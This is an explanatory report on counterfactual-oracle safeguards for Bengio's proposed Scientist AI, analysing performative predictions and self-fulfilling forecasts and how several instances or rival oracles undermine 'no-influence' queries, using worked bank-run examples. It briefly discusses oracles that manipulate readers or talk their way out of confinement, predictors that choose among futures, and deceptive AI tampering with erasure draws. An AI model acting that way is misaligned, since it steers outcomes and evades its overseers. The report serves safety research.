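# Other instances and earlier versions of a Scientist AI in its own counterfactual queries

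## The Scientist AI and questions about a world without its answer

The Scientist AI is a proposed AI that estimates how likely things are and has no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads its development at LawZero, a non-profit organisation he founded. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose the design as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to bring about some outcome. They argue that an agent with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gather power, and that a system that only explains and predicts would lack those reasons.

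People would still read a Scientist AI's answers and act on them. One proposed safeguard is therefore to ask the system what would happen if its answer had no influence on the world. That question needs some care even for one answer, and much more for a system that gives millions.

### What the Predictor computes

The Predictor is the part of the Scientist AI that answers questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a query to the Predictor as a statement y, whose truth is in question, and a context x, which the Predictor takes as given. The Predictor returns a number between 0 and 1, written Q(y | x) and read as "the probability of y given x". One of the paper's examples of a statement is that it rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030. If the context states that a warm, wet front reached Ontario the day before, the Predictor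 might return 0.7. With no such context, it would return something closer to the share of rainy New Year's Days in the records.

The number approximates a Bayesian posterior. Computing a posterior starts with a prior, which spreads belief over many possible causal accounts of the world and may, for instance, favour accounts with short descriptions. The calculation then uses a fixed dataset to shift belief toward the accounts that made those observations likely. The resulting spread of belief is the posterior. The posterior probability of rain in Montreal is the average of the probabilities under all the accounts, weighted by the posterior belief in each. No computer can calculate this exactly for a model of the whole world, so the Predictor is a neural network trained to approximate it.

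The appeal for safety is that the prior and the data determine one correct output for every query, except in contexts of probability zero, where the posterior is undefined. Nobody's preferences about the future affect that output. Training corrects the Predictor when it departs from the posterior and never rewards it because releasing an answer turned out well.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

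Weather forecasts don't affect the rain, but forecasts about a bank affect what its depositors do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) calls predictions performative when they influence the outcome they aim to predict.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work through a case of this kind. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, and readers consult it when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run is then a function of the published one:

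f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the newspaper prints 0.3, the formula gives a true chance of about 0.25, so the forecast is too high. If it prints 0.7, the true chance is about 0.72, so the forecast is too low. The published number and the true chance agree at exactly three values, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. An answer that is still correct after its own effects are counted is called self-consistent or, mathematically, a fixed point of f.

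The newspaper's forecast is accurate if it prints 0.1, in which case the bank very probably survives, or 0.9, in which case the bank very probably fails. The middle value is less stable. If the newspaper prints 0.5 and then keeps correcting its forecast to the true chance of failure that the last one produced, the forecast drifts down to 0.1. If it starts from 0.7, it climbs to 0.9.

The number of self-consistent answers to a question depends on the shape of f. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a continuous f always has at least one, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It has exactly one if changing the published forecast always moves the true chance by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. The bank example breaks this condition because, near 0.6, raising the forecast by one point raises the true chance by more than 1.2 points.

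There may also be no correct forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half. Distancing always prevents the wave of infections, which otherwise always comes. Any forecast above one half therefore makes the true probability 0, and any forecast at or below one half makes it 1, so no published forecast can be right. Brouwer's theorem does not apply here because the true probability jumps at one half.

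Long before AI, economists debated whether a prediction can be correct if it is made public. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces the debate to 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern doubted that this was possible for social events. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used Brouwer's theorem to show that correct public predictions can exist.

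Questions with several correct answers are a problem for AI safety. Bengio and his co-authors pointed out in 2025 that even a system that only predicts could then choose freely among self-fulfilling prophecies, and so among futures. Heitzig worries that the system could learn to use any rule for picking among them to influence the outcome. Scoring the system on how its forecasts turn out does not help much. Under the usual logarithmic score, a forecaster of the bank run can expect a better result at 0.1 or 0.9 than at 0.6, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. Training on such a score would favour forecasts that make the bank's fate predictable, whether it stays solvent or is ruined. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the best-scoring forecast is in general not self-consistent, so the score can reward a forecaster for being somewhat wrong.

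### Supposing that the answer has no influence

As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 changing the question from how likely an event is to how likely it would be if the AI's output had no influence on reality, for instance because someone deletes it at once. The supposition can be false, as long as it is consistent with everything else the system takes as given.

In the bank example, asking what would happen if the newspaper printed nothing removes the loop. Oesterheld and colleagues do not say how likely a run is in that case, but suppose the probability is 0.2. Then 0.2 is the only answer to the counterfactual question, so the system does not have to choose between self-fulfilling prophecies.

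The idea derives from AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle. In this literature, an oracle is an AI confined to answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed for the worst case, an oracle that seeks reward, is arbitrarily intelligent, and could talk its way out of confinement if the right words reached a human reader.

1. The oracle gives its answer. With some small probability an "erasure" then happens, and no human ever sees the answer.
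2. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the event in question, compares it with the hidden answer and pays out a reward for accuracy.
3. If no erasure happens, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can receive a reward only in worlds where nobody reads its answer, so manipulating readers doesn't increase its reward. Its best policy is to report E(F | E), the expected value of the quantity F given the erasure E. A later paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), draws the design as a twin network, which represents both the actual world and a counterfactual one where no one reads the answer. The reward depends only on the counterfactual world.

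Armstrong and O'Rourke also ran a small experiment that shows how an oracle trained this way can be wrong once people read its answers. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies in a market where a published prediction partly confirms itself. A company's real profit is 70% of what it would have been without a published prediction, plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicted. If a company would have earned 6, the trained oracle answers 6, which is correct for the world where nobody reads it. When people do read it, the company earns 7.8. Under this formula, only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error shrank to zero in the episodes where its answer was erased and stayed well above zero in the others.

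This oracle still works for a reward, which a Scientist AI is not supposed to do. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Armstrong replaced the reward-seeker with a plain predictor of the next observation, and had it predict as though it had just received a message that its output was erased. Its answers then describe what would have happened had we not seen the prediction. He observed that finding a self-confirming prediction takes a good understanding of how the world will react to it, whereas the definition of a counterfactual prediction is not circular.

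Heitzig objects that the counterfactual question describes the wrong world. Whoever asks it intends to read the answer, so the premise "I never learn this" is false from the start. He is plainly right about accuracy, and the companies' profits show how far an answer can miss. The objection matters less for the safeguard's purpose, which was to keep the system from choosing among futures. The safeguard still does this when the answer is 6 and the company goes on to earn 7.8. The counterfactual answer can also serve as a baseline. Armstrong suggested comparing the predictions made with and without the supposed erasure to measure how far the prediction might be manipulating its readers.

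### The computed answer and the released answer

By 2026, Bengio and colleagues were distinguishing more explicitly between two things that "the output" had previously covered. Q(y | x) is the probability that the Predictor computes, and Q̃(y | x) is what the system releases for that query. The Scaffold, which is ordinary program code, calls the Predictor and determines what to release. It can release an answer that differs from the computed one, or withhold the answer and release the symbol noprediction, but the Predictor computes a number in every case.

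A released answer affects the world, unlike a computation that stays inside the machine, so Bengio and colleagues include released answers among the variables that the Predictor can reason about. To ask about the effects of these answers, they use an intervention, written do(·), a notation from the study of causality. An intervention sets a variable from outside, which changes the variable's effects but not its usual causes.

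In the bank example, learning that the system has released a forecast of 0.9 is evidence about the bank, because the system presumably had data pointing to trouble. If someone instead overrides the system and sets the released forecast to 0.9, that is no evidence about the bank's books, and it should change only beliefs about what depositors will do next. The 2026 design requires the Predictor to treat released answers in the second way, so supposing that an answer is released may change its estimates about the future but never about the past.

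With this in hand the Scaffold can put the question

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

which reads: how likely is y, given x, if the system releases q as its answer to this very query? Each candidate q yields a single number, whatever loops the world contains. In a non-technical account of the design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe training as built from questions of this kind, posed for various values of q. They add that getting accurate answers to them remains an open problem.

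Self-consistency returns at the next step as a condition on what to release. The number q should equal the Predictor's estimate of y if q is released. If several values meet this condition, the Scaffold picks one by criteria that people have written down and can audit, such as preferring the candidate with the lower predicted risk of harm. If none does, it can release a value that comes close. The system still has to choose among futures, but the choice is now made in code that people can read rather than inside a neural network, where nobody could inspect it.

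The counterfactual question of 2025 translates naturally into this notation. Replacing q with noprediction gives a query for the probability of y if the system withholds its answer. Bengio and colleagues use the same method in their guardrail, which compares the predicted risk of harm from releasing an answer with the risk from withholding it.

### One output and very many answers

The notation also lets one specify how much a counterfactual removes. An instance is a single run of a Predictor to answer one query. Instances carry no memory from one query to the next, and in the 2025 description two calls with identical inputs give identical results. A version is a Predictor trained on a particular dataset. People may later record what happened after its answers went out and include those records in a larger dataset used to train the next version.

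Bengio and colleagues state two suppositions about withheld answers. In the first, the system gives noprediction for one query and its rule for every other query stays the same. This report calls that single removal, meaning that one released answer has no influence while all the others keep theirs. In the second, the system gives noprediction for every query. That is the extreme case of joint removal, which supposes that a whole set of released answers has no influence. Because Q̃ assigns one value to each query, two instances that answer exactly the same query share a released answer, and single removal withholds it for both. If the second instance answers a slightly reworded query, it has its own released answer, which single removal leaves in place.

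The 2025 proposal refers to "the AI's output", as if there were only one. A working Scientist AI would answer slightly different questions about the same bank from the newspaper, the bank's treasurer, the regulator and any number of depositors. The proposal also adds a second instance to judge whether revealing the first one's answer might do harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke had already described a two-oracle version of this problem. They warned that if people respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first may predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. The first oracle then reports E(F | E₁), with only its own answer erased, instead of the intended E(F | E₁, E₂), with both erased. Bengio and colleagues state the Scientist AI's safety guarantee for a single Predictor and leave deployments of several interacting Predictors to future work. A user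 who asks what would happen if "the output" had no influence has therefore not specified whether the other answers are still available, and the depositors may be reading those.

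## Why removing one instance can leave the answer almost unchanged

Suppose the newspaper withholds its forecast about the bank, but several thousand depositors have already asked the same Scientist AI much the same question. Readers who would have seen a forecast of 0.9 in the paper still see about 0.9 on their phones. The newspaper's counterfactual question then describes a world where many people still see the system's forecasts, so its answer may differ little from the answer to the ordinary question.

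### Why instances agree

Human forecasters disagree partly because they know different things and remember different cases. Instances of one version have the same network weights, trained on the same data, and keep no memory of earlier queries. An instance that runs after ten thousand depositors have received answers therefore starts in the same state as the first instance.

Bengio and colleagues rule out lasting memory for safety, because an agent could use it to store goals and keep track of its situation. The rule also removes one way two instances could come to differ.

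Removing a single instance deals with identical queries, but not with rewordings. "Will the bank suffer a run in June?" and "Will depositors rush to empty their accounts at the bank in June?" count as separate queries, but a good Predictor should give them nearly the same probability, because the answer to both is yes in nearly the same circumstances. Bengio and colleagues list invariance under paraphrase and translation among the tests of whether a Predictor captures the meaning of its statements. The better a Predictor does on those tests, the more closely its instances will agree.

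The instances' answers could still differ. The bank's treasurer might add confidential accounts to the context and get a different number. The 2026 design also lets the Predictor average over a small random sample of possible explanations, which could add some noise. But a mistaken belief stored in the shared weights would still push all the answers in the same direction, even if the instances exchanged no messages and had no common goal.

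### Two assassins and one victim

A similar problem arises in the philosophy of causation. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that a cause is something that makes a difference. He said that an event e that occurred depends causally on an earlier event c if e would not have occurred without c.

Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, each with a fatal shot. Removing either shot alone makes no difference to whether the victim dies, although the victim would live if both were removed. Philosophers call this overdetermination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis thought such cases were relatively rare, and unsuitable for testing a theory because people have no clear judgements about them. Overdetermination could be common for software that runs in thousands of copies.

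Lewis distinguished overdetermination from preemption. In an example of preemption, two assassins take aim, and the second holds fire on seeing the first shoot. Without the first shot, the victim would still have died, but only because the second assassin would have fired. Armstrong and O'Rourke's warning about asking a second oracle after an erasure also describes preemption, since people consult the second oracle only if the first one's answer is missing. This back-up would not appear in a list of released answers, so finding it requires predicting what people would do if they got no answer.

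Withholding one answer by intervention leaves the weights and the data as they were, so the other answers remain. Lewis's standard reading of a counterfactual likewise keeps the past as it was until about the time of the supposed change. One might infer from a missing answer that the system has broken down and that its other answers are missing too, but Lewis excluded this kind of reasoning from tests of causal dependence.

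### Two illustrations with a bank

The size of the problem depends on how people respond to the forecasts. The following two examples apply the definitions of single and joint removal to a simple bank, using invented numbers.

In the first example, N instances each receive a different rewording of the question whether there will be a run. Depositors respond to s, the average of the N released forecasts, and a withheld forecast counts as 0. The chance of a run is

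0.05 + 0.9s

Suppose every instance correctly answers the single-removal question, and all of them release the same number q. For any one instance, its own forecast counts as 0 and the other N − 1 forecasts equal q, so the average is q(N − 1)/N. The answer is correct if

q = 0.05 + 0.9q(N − 1)/N

which gives

q = 0.05 / (1 − 0.9(N − 1)/N)

| Number of instances | Answer under single removal | Chance of a run once all release that answer |
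|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.132 |
| 10 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| 100 | 0.459 | 0.463 |

As N grows, the answer approaches 0.5. This is also the self-consistent answer when no instance is removed, since 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5, so with enough instances the counterfactual and ordinary questions have nearly the same answer. Under joint removal, s is 0 and the answer is 0.05 for every N.

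The single-removal answers also become more accurate as N grows. One instance on its own forecasts 0.05, and the chance of a run is almost twice that. A hundred instances forecast 0.459, and the chance is 0.463. Their forecast is this accurate because supposing that one of them is absent hardly changes anything. Someone who compared the forecasts with events would probably be pleased with the hundred instances, even though they leave the bank much worse off. If all hundred answered the joint-removal question instead, they would release 0.05 and the chance of a run would be 0.095.

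Lewis later extended his definition to chance events, so that an event depends on a cause if its chance would have been much lower without that cause. Withholding any one of the hundred forecasts lowers the chance of a run from 0.463 to 0.459. By this test the run depends on no single forecast, although together the forecasts raised its chance from 0.05 to 0.463.

In the second example, depositors ignore the forecasts until the average s exceeds 0.4, and then they panic. The chance of a run is 0.95 above that threshold and 0.05 otherwise. If there is only one instance and it supposes its own answer is absent, then s = 0, so it can only answer 0.05.

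With two instances there are two self-consistent answers. If both release 0.05, removing one leaves an average of 0.025, which is below the threshold, so 0.05 is correct. If both release 0.95, removing one leaves an average of 0.475, which is still above the threshold, so 0.95 is also correct. The counterfactual was supposed to leave only one possible answer, but a single rewording makes both possible again, one where the bank survives and one where it fails.

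This is overdetermination in the strict sense. If ten instances all release 0.95, withholding any five forecasts still leaves the average at 0.475, and it falls below the threshold only when a sixth is withheld. In the first example, each forecast had a small effect of its own, and the answer stayed unique because raising the other forecasts by one point never raised the chance of a run by more than 0.9 points.

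Bengio and colleagues could reply that the posterior includes beliefs about what the other instances will release, so the Predictor still has one correct output even in the threshold example.

This is correct, but the one correct output now depends on the Predictor's belief about the other instance. Let w be the probability that the other instance releases 0.95 rather than 0.05. The answer under single removal is then 0.05 + 0.9w. A Predictor that is sure of the low forecast answers 0.05, and one that is sure of the high forecast answers 0.95. In each case the other instance gives the same answer, so the Predictor's belief proves correct. If the Predictor thinks the two forecasts are equally likely, it answers 0.5. Both instances then release 0.5, the average exceeds 0.4, and the bank very probably fails.

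So the other instances remain in the loop even when the posterior is unique. The result then depends on prior beliefs about what the system will release, and somebody has to choose that prior. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a random walk that the released predictions influence. They assume a uniform prior over released predictions and note that the conclusion depends on this choice.

### Oracles that predict one another

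The problem can also arise between different systems. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind have each built a counterfactual oracle and ask it about the price of semiconductors. OpenAI's oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own forecast, but it takes into account that people will see DeepMind's. DeepMind's oracle does the same in reverse.

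Each oracle then has to work out what the other will forecast and how buyers will react. If the oracles forecast the bank run in Oesterheld and colleagues' example, each predicting the result of publishing the other's latest number, their forecasts would drift to 0.1 or 0.9, as the newspaper's do when it keeps correcting itself. This would happen even though each oracle assumes its own forecast stays hidden.

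Hudson and Treutlein conclude that the only stable predictions are self-consistent ones, and that the pair of oracles in effect searches for them. That holds when forecasts reinforce themselves but can fail when they defeat themselves. In the pandemic example of Boeken and colleagues, a forecast above one half triggers distancing, which prevents the wave of infections. Suppose one oracle forecasts 1 and the other forecasts 0. If people saw only the 0, they would not keep their distance and the wave would come, as the first oracle forecast. If they saw only the 1, they would keep their distance and the wave would not come, as the second oracle forecast. Each oracle is right about the world in which its own forecast is hidden, so the pair is stable even though no single forecast in this example is self-consistent. Two instances of the same Predictor could not easily disagree like this, because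 they tend to give the same answer to the same question.

Hudson and Treutlein also consider oracles that each suppose they do not exist at all. With n such oracles, each predicts a world that contains the other n − 1. Each of those predicts a world with n − 2 oracles, and this continues until none are left. The final answer comes from n rounds of prediction, unless it reaches a self-consistent value earlier and stays there.

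This procedure gives different results in the two bank examples. Assume that depositors respond to the average forecast of whichever oracles exist. In the first example, the answer still rises toward 0.5 as the number of oracles grows. A lone oracle answers 0.05. With two oracles, each predicts the effect of a forecast of 0.05 and answers 0.095, and with three, each answers 0.136. The answer reaches 0.326 with ten oracles and comes within 0.0001 of 0.5 with a hundred. In the threshold example, the answer starts at 0.05, which is too low to cause a panic, and stays there however many oracles exist. Supposing that the oracle doesn't exist therefore removes the choice between two answers in that example.

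Even when there is only one oracle, its counterfactual prediction can involve others. When people ask it an important question, that is evidence that they want an oracle's answer, so an oracle that assumes it does not exist may predict that they will build another one and ask that instead. Hudson and Treutlein argue that the same reasoning applies to the new oracle, and to its replacement, until the chain reaches a self-consistent answer. They propose having the oracle assume a world where no oracle can exist, but they do not know how to train a system to do this.

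They even claim that, in a collection of oracles, one that supposes only its own answers are hidden is indistinguishable from one that does not suppose this. The first bank example suggests that this claim is too strong for small collections. With ten instances, the single-removal answer of 0.263 lies about halfway between the joint-removal answer and the fully self-consistent one. Their argument also assumes that the oracles can predict each other well. This is hard to satisfy for rival companies with secret models, but easier for two instances of one Predictor, since each could in principle find the other's output by doing the same computation.

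### Hiding answers at random during training

So far we have assumed that the oracles answer the intended question, and the problem came from the question itself. But developers also have to train a system to answer as though its output were hidden, and other answers can interfere with this training too.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's method hides a small, random share of the oracle's answers and rewards the oracle only for those. Wei Dai restates the method in ordinary machine learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. An "erasure" means that the developers have selected the case for training. Dai stresses that the oracle must have no causal influence on the outcome used as the correct answer. Until the outcome is known, people may look at the question but not at the oracle's answer.

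The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described much the same procedure, which he called counterfactual oversight. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the developers wait until the system has handled a case, then decide at random whether to use it as training data. If the system cannot predict the result, it cannot tell training cases from ordinary ones, so good behaviour in training should carry over to the rest. This guarantee covers the cases the system sees, but does not ensure that the outcomes are free of the system's influence.

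Hudson and Treutlein point out that an oracle's answers can still influence the outcome when the draw hides one of them. The people who run the oracle want the answer, so they are likely to ask again, perhaps in other words or by splitting the question into parts, and then act on the second answer. The developers record the outcome as what happens when the oracle's prediction stays hidden, although people have read its prediction on the same subject. The oracle therefore learns to predict a world that its own answers have helped to shape.

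Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule against asking a second oracle after an erasure would prevent the most obvious version of this. They also allow several questions to share one erasure, which hides all of those answers together. Neither measure helps against other people's oracles. A commenter on Dai's post imagined several groups that each use a counterfactual oracle but hide their answers at different times. Whenever one group hides its forecast, the others' forecasts are still public, so the oracles learn from each other's influence.

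When Dai asked for a specific example, the commenter suggested groups that predict the stock market. One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's fictional companies can again illustrate this with numbers. It earns 6 when nobody publishes a forecast, and 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast once people read one. Suppose two groups train one oracle each, and either forecast has this full effect when the other is hidden.

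1. Both oracles start with the answer 6, which is correct for a world without forecasts.
2. The first group hides its forecast. The public reads the other 6, the company earns 7.8, and the first oracle learns to answer 7.8.
3. The second group hides its forecast. The public reads 7.8, the company earns 8.88, and the second oracle learns to answer 8.88.
4. The next hidden case teaches the first oracle to answer about 9.53.

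The answers keep rising towards 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that the method was meant to avoid. Both groups have followed the rules, since each trains its oracle only on cases where that oracle's answer was hidden.

Occasional overlaps help very little. If each group hides 1% of its forecasts at random and independently, both forecasts are hidden in only 1% of either oracle's training cases. An oracle that learns the average outcome of its training cases settles at about 10.39. If the groups hide 10% each, the result is still about 9.5. Both oracles would keep answering 6 only if the groups always hid their forecasts together.

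Some designs train without randomly hiding real answers, so nobody has to ask a question again to see its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) erases answers only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, while people read every actual answer. The Scientist AI likewise learns from a fixed dataset and answers the counterfactual question from its causal model, but that model still needs evidence about what happens when an answer is missing.

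Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which released predictions affect the outcome, and adding the results to the training data. Such an experiment would have to control for rewordings, because withholding one answer while nearly identical ones remained available would make almost no difference. That result would correctly measure the effect of removing one answer, but it would greatly underestimate the system's total influence.

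### When removing one answer is enough

Removing a single answer works well if no other answer can take its place. The clearest case is a lone forecast, where N = 1 in the bank examples and nobody would ask again.

One forecast among many can still have nearly all the influence. Suppose that in the first bank example depositors give 90% of their attention to the newspaper's forecast and divide the rest among many small instances. Under single removal, the newspaper's answer is about 0.06, close to the 0.05 of joint removal. Each small instance answers about 0.11, because removing its own forecast leaves the newspaper's in place. Each answer depends on its share of the total influence, so two instances with the same data can correctly give different answers when their shares differ.

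Removing one instance also reveals its influence when its answer is pivotal, meaning that it decides the outcome by itself. In the threshold example with ten instances, suppose that five release 0.95 and the other five release nothing. The average is 0.475, and removing any one of the five would lower it to 0.38, so each of them decides whether there is a panic. But this requires a particular split. Instances that agree with one another will more often all release a high forecast or all release a low one, and then none of them is pivotal.

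The other answers also do little harm if people largely ignore them. If the factor 0.9 in the first example were 0.1, the single-removal answer would not exceed 0.056, however many instances there were.

Finally, the remaining answers may concern unrelated subjects. Someone who asks about the bank has no reason to imagine that the system's forecasts of rain in Montreal are missing too. The bank operates in a world that includes those forecasts, so removing them would only make the counterfactual less realistic.

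It can be hard to tell which subjects are unrelated. Hudson and Treutlein warn that when questions are logically connected, the answers to some can reveal a hidden answer to another. For example, a reader could roughly estimate the probability the system assigns to a run from its forecast of the bank's bond price, even if the forecast doesn't mention depositors.

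## Three meanings of "without this answer", and which are coherent

Even if the newspaper knew exactly which of the system's answers affected the bank, it would still have to decide what it means for one of them to be missing. It could use conditioning, which means considering only the possible worlds in which nobody saw the answer and checking how often the bank suffers a run in them. It could use intervention, which means starting from the world as it is, blocking the answer from outside, and following the effects. Or it could suppose a changed computation, in which the calculation behind the answer gave a different output wherever anyone ran it.

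All three meanings give the same result when a coin toss hides a single answer. They give different results when other instances run the same computation and so produce the same answer.

Proposals for a Scientist AI have given "without this answer" more than one meaning. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues treated "the output has no influence" as a condition in the query, and by 2026 they were using interventions. Fornasiere and colleagues describe asking the system about an event "if you were to output q", which could mean an intervention or a changed computation. None of these works compares the readings for several instances, so the comparisons below apply their definitions to the bank, with invented numbers.

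### What a missing answer is evidence of

Conditioning treats the missing answer as evidence, which may tell us something about the bank. Suppose one bank in ten is shaky, and the newspaper's editor calls the bank before printing a forecast. The editor drops the forecast in 1% of cases if the bank is sound, and in 40% if it is shaky, because a shaky bank's lawyers get involved. When no forecast is printed, a shaky bank suffers a run with probability 0.5 and a sound one with probability 0.05.

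About 82% of banks whose forecasts never appeared are shaky, so conditioning on the missing forecast gives a chance of about 0.42. Intervening to block the forecast gives 0.095, because a jammed printing press is no evidence about whether the bank is shaky.

Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this problem because the draw that erases an answer has nothing to do with the bank.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to get safe predictions from language models by choosing what they condition on, describes a more extreme case. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model that conditions on people ignoring it may infer that something strange has happened, such as a deceptive AI having already taken control. The study also recommends using a random draw, where people commit in advance to ignoring the output if, say, a quantum random number generator produces a certain rare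 number. Even then, that number is some evidence that a deceptive AI has tampered with the generator.

That evidence grows quickly if several answers are hidden. Suppose each answer has its own draw, which hides it one time in a thousand, and the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a hostile AI that controls the draws and hides every answer. After one hidden answer, the probability of the hostile AI is about 0.1%. After two it is 50%, and after three it is 99.9%. If a single draw hides all the answers together, the probability stays at 0.1%, however many answers there are. Conditioning is therefore a safe way to remove several answers together only if somebody links their draws in advance.

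Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a guardrail could reject queries whose premises are extremely improbable. With separate draws, such a guardrail would soon reject a query about what happens if all the answers go unseen.

### Premises with probability zero

The probability of y given x is a ratio:

P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x)

If x has probability zero, this is 0/0, which is undefined. Training can't supply a value, because any prediction then satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. They regard it as a safety problem because a system that can give any answer without penalty could pick the one that steers the world, which the counterfactual question was supposed to prevent.

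An answer can be hidden without giving the premise probability zero, since a clerk can delete one copy of a forecast while another survives. The problem arises when the premise is about what the instances output. Suppose the model assigns probability 1 to two instances performing the same computation on the same input and producing the same output. If it is then queried for the probability of a bank run, given that one instance output 0.05 and the other 0.95, the premise has probability zero, so every answer is as good as any other. The same happens if "without this answer" means that one instance output a blank while the other output 0.95.

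Allowing a tiny chance of disagreement makes the ratio well defined, but the answer then depends entirely on why the instances disagree. Suppose a hardware fault has probability ε, and the chance of a run after a fault is 0.1. Sabotage by somebody who wants a run has probability kε, and the chance of a run is then 0.8. Given that the instances disagree for one of these reasons, the chance of a run is

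(0.1 + 0.8k) / (1 + k)

Because ε cancels out, the answer does not depend on how small ε is. It is 0.45 if sabotage and faults are equally likely, and 0.73 if sabotage is nine times as likely. But when ε is exactly zero, the ratio between the probabilities of the two explanations is undefined, and so is the answer.

Boeken and colleagues face a similar problem when they define a correct forecast for an action that nobody will take once the forecast is out. They solve it with an intervention, which sets the action from outside instead of looking for worlds where it happened.

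### Blocking one answer while its twins remain

An intervention sets one variable without changing how the others work, so one instance's release can be blank while its twin releases 0.95, even if that would never happen in the ordinary course of events. The twin network in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* and the planning world in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* both represent a missing answer as this kind of change in a second, modelled world.

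So the premise is coherent, but the result can still be hard to pin down. With the first answer blocked, the chance of a run depends on the twin's answer, r. Call this chance g(r). The twin is answering the same question by the same method, so r is also the number that the first instance is trying to compute. A correct answer has to satisfy

r = g(r)

If g is continuous, Brouwer's theorem again guarantees at least one such answer. The same holds when many reworded queries have different answers that depend on one another. In the earlier example where depositors respond to the average forecast, g(r) = 0.05 + 0.45r for two instances, and the answer is 0.091.

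A consistent answer may not exist if people react abruptly. Suppose the regulator rescues the bank whenever somebody publishes a forecast above one half, and the bank suffers a run exactly when there is no rescue. A lone instance still has a correct answer, which is 1, because if its answer is blocked, there is no forecast, so there is no rescue and the bank suffers a run.

The question of what would happen without this one answer has a solution when there is only one instance, but not when there is also a twin whose answer stays public. If the twin's forecast is above one half, the regulator rescues the bank and the correct answer is 0. If the forecast is one half or less, there is no rescue and the correct answer is 1. Since the twins must give the same answer, no number is correct.

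Boeken and colleagues handle such cases by asking for conditional forecasts, in this case how likely a run is if the regulator steps in and how likely it is if the regulator does not. The answers are 0 and 1, and they remain correct whatever any instance publishes. This works if forecasts affect the outcome only through the action in question, so it suits a single regulator better than a crowd of depositors. For an ordinary run, one would have to ask how likely a run is given who withdraws their money, which is nearly the same as being told the outcome.

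### Oracles that answer at random

Self-defeating questions can have consistent answers if the answers may be random. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes programs that can flip coins and consult an oracle about each other or themselves. A program can ask the oracle whether some program M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

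A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than one half, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the answer is always yes, the program always returns 0, and if the answer is always no, it always returns 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the answer is yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and both answers are allowed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which uses these oracles in a theory of agents that predict one another, notes that only a random coin flip resolves the paradox.

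Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently. They also show how to find its answers for suitable finite sets of questions by solving a game. For much broader problems, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) obtains limit-computable strategies. This means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but there is no general way to tell when it has.

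The regulator could ask a reflective oracle whether a run is more likely than not, and rescue the bank if the answer is yes. The oracle would return yes half the time, and the bank would suffer a run half the time. This works only because the regulator sees a yes or a no. If the oracle published the probability 0.5, the regulator would do nothing and the run would be certain.

A Scientist AI could not easily use this solution. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that separate calls to the oracle are independent, even for the same question, so two instances could give opposite answers. The 2025 design for the Scientist AI requires identical calls to give identical results. If the two instances shared a coin flip, one that got a yes could infer that the other had also said yes, so the regulator would step in and yes would be wrong.

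Randomness also doesn't help when there are too many consistent answers. If a program queries the oracle with the same question about itself but then does what the answer implies, the oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or flip a fair coin, and it will be right in each case. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the same problem in a language model that believes it is predicting its own output, because whatever it writes is a good prediction of what it would write. Heitzig proposes reporting a set of values so that the system has nothing to choose.

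### Treating the other answers as unknown

In their 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues avoid the equation r = g(r). The Predictor instead averages g(r) over the answers its twin might release, weighted by probability, so self-consistency matters only when the Scaffold chooses what to release.

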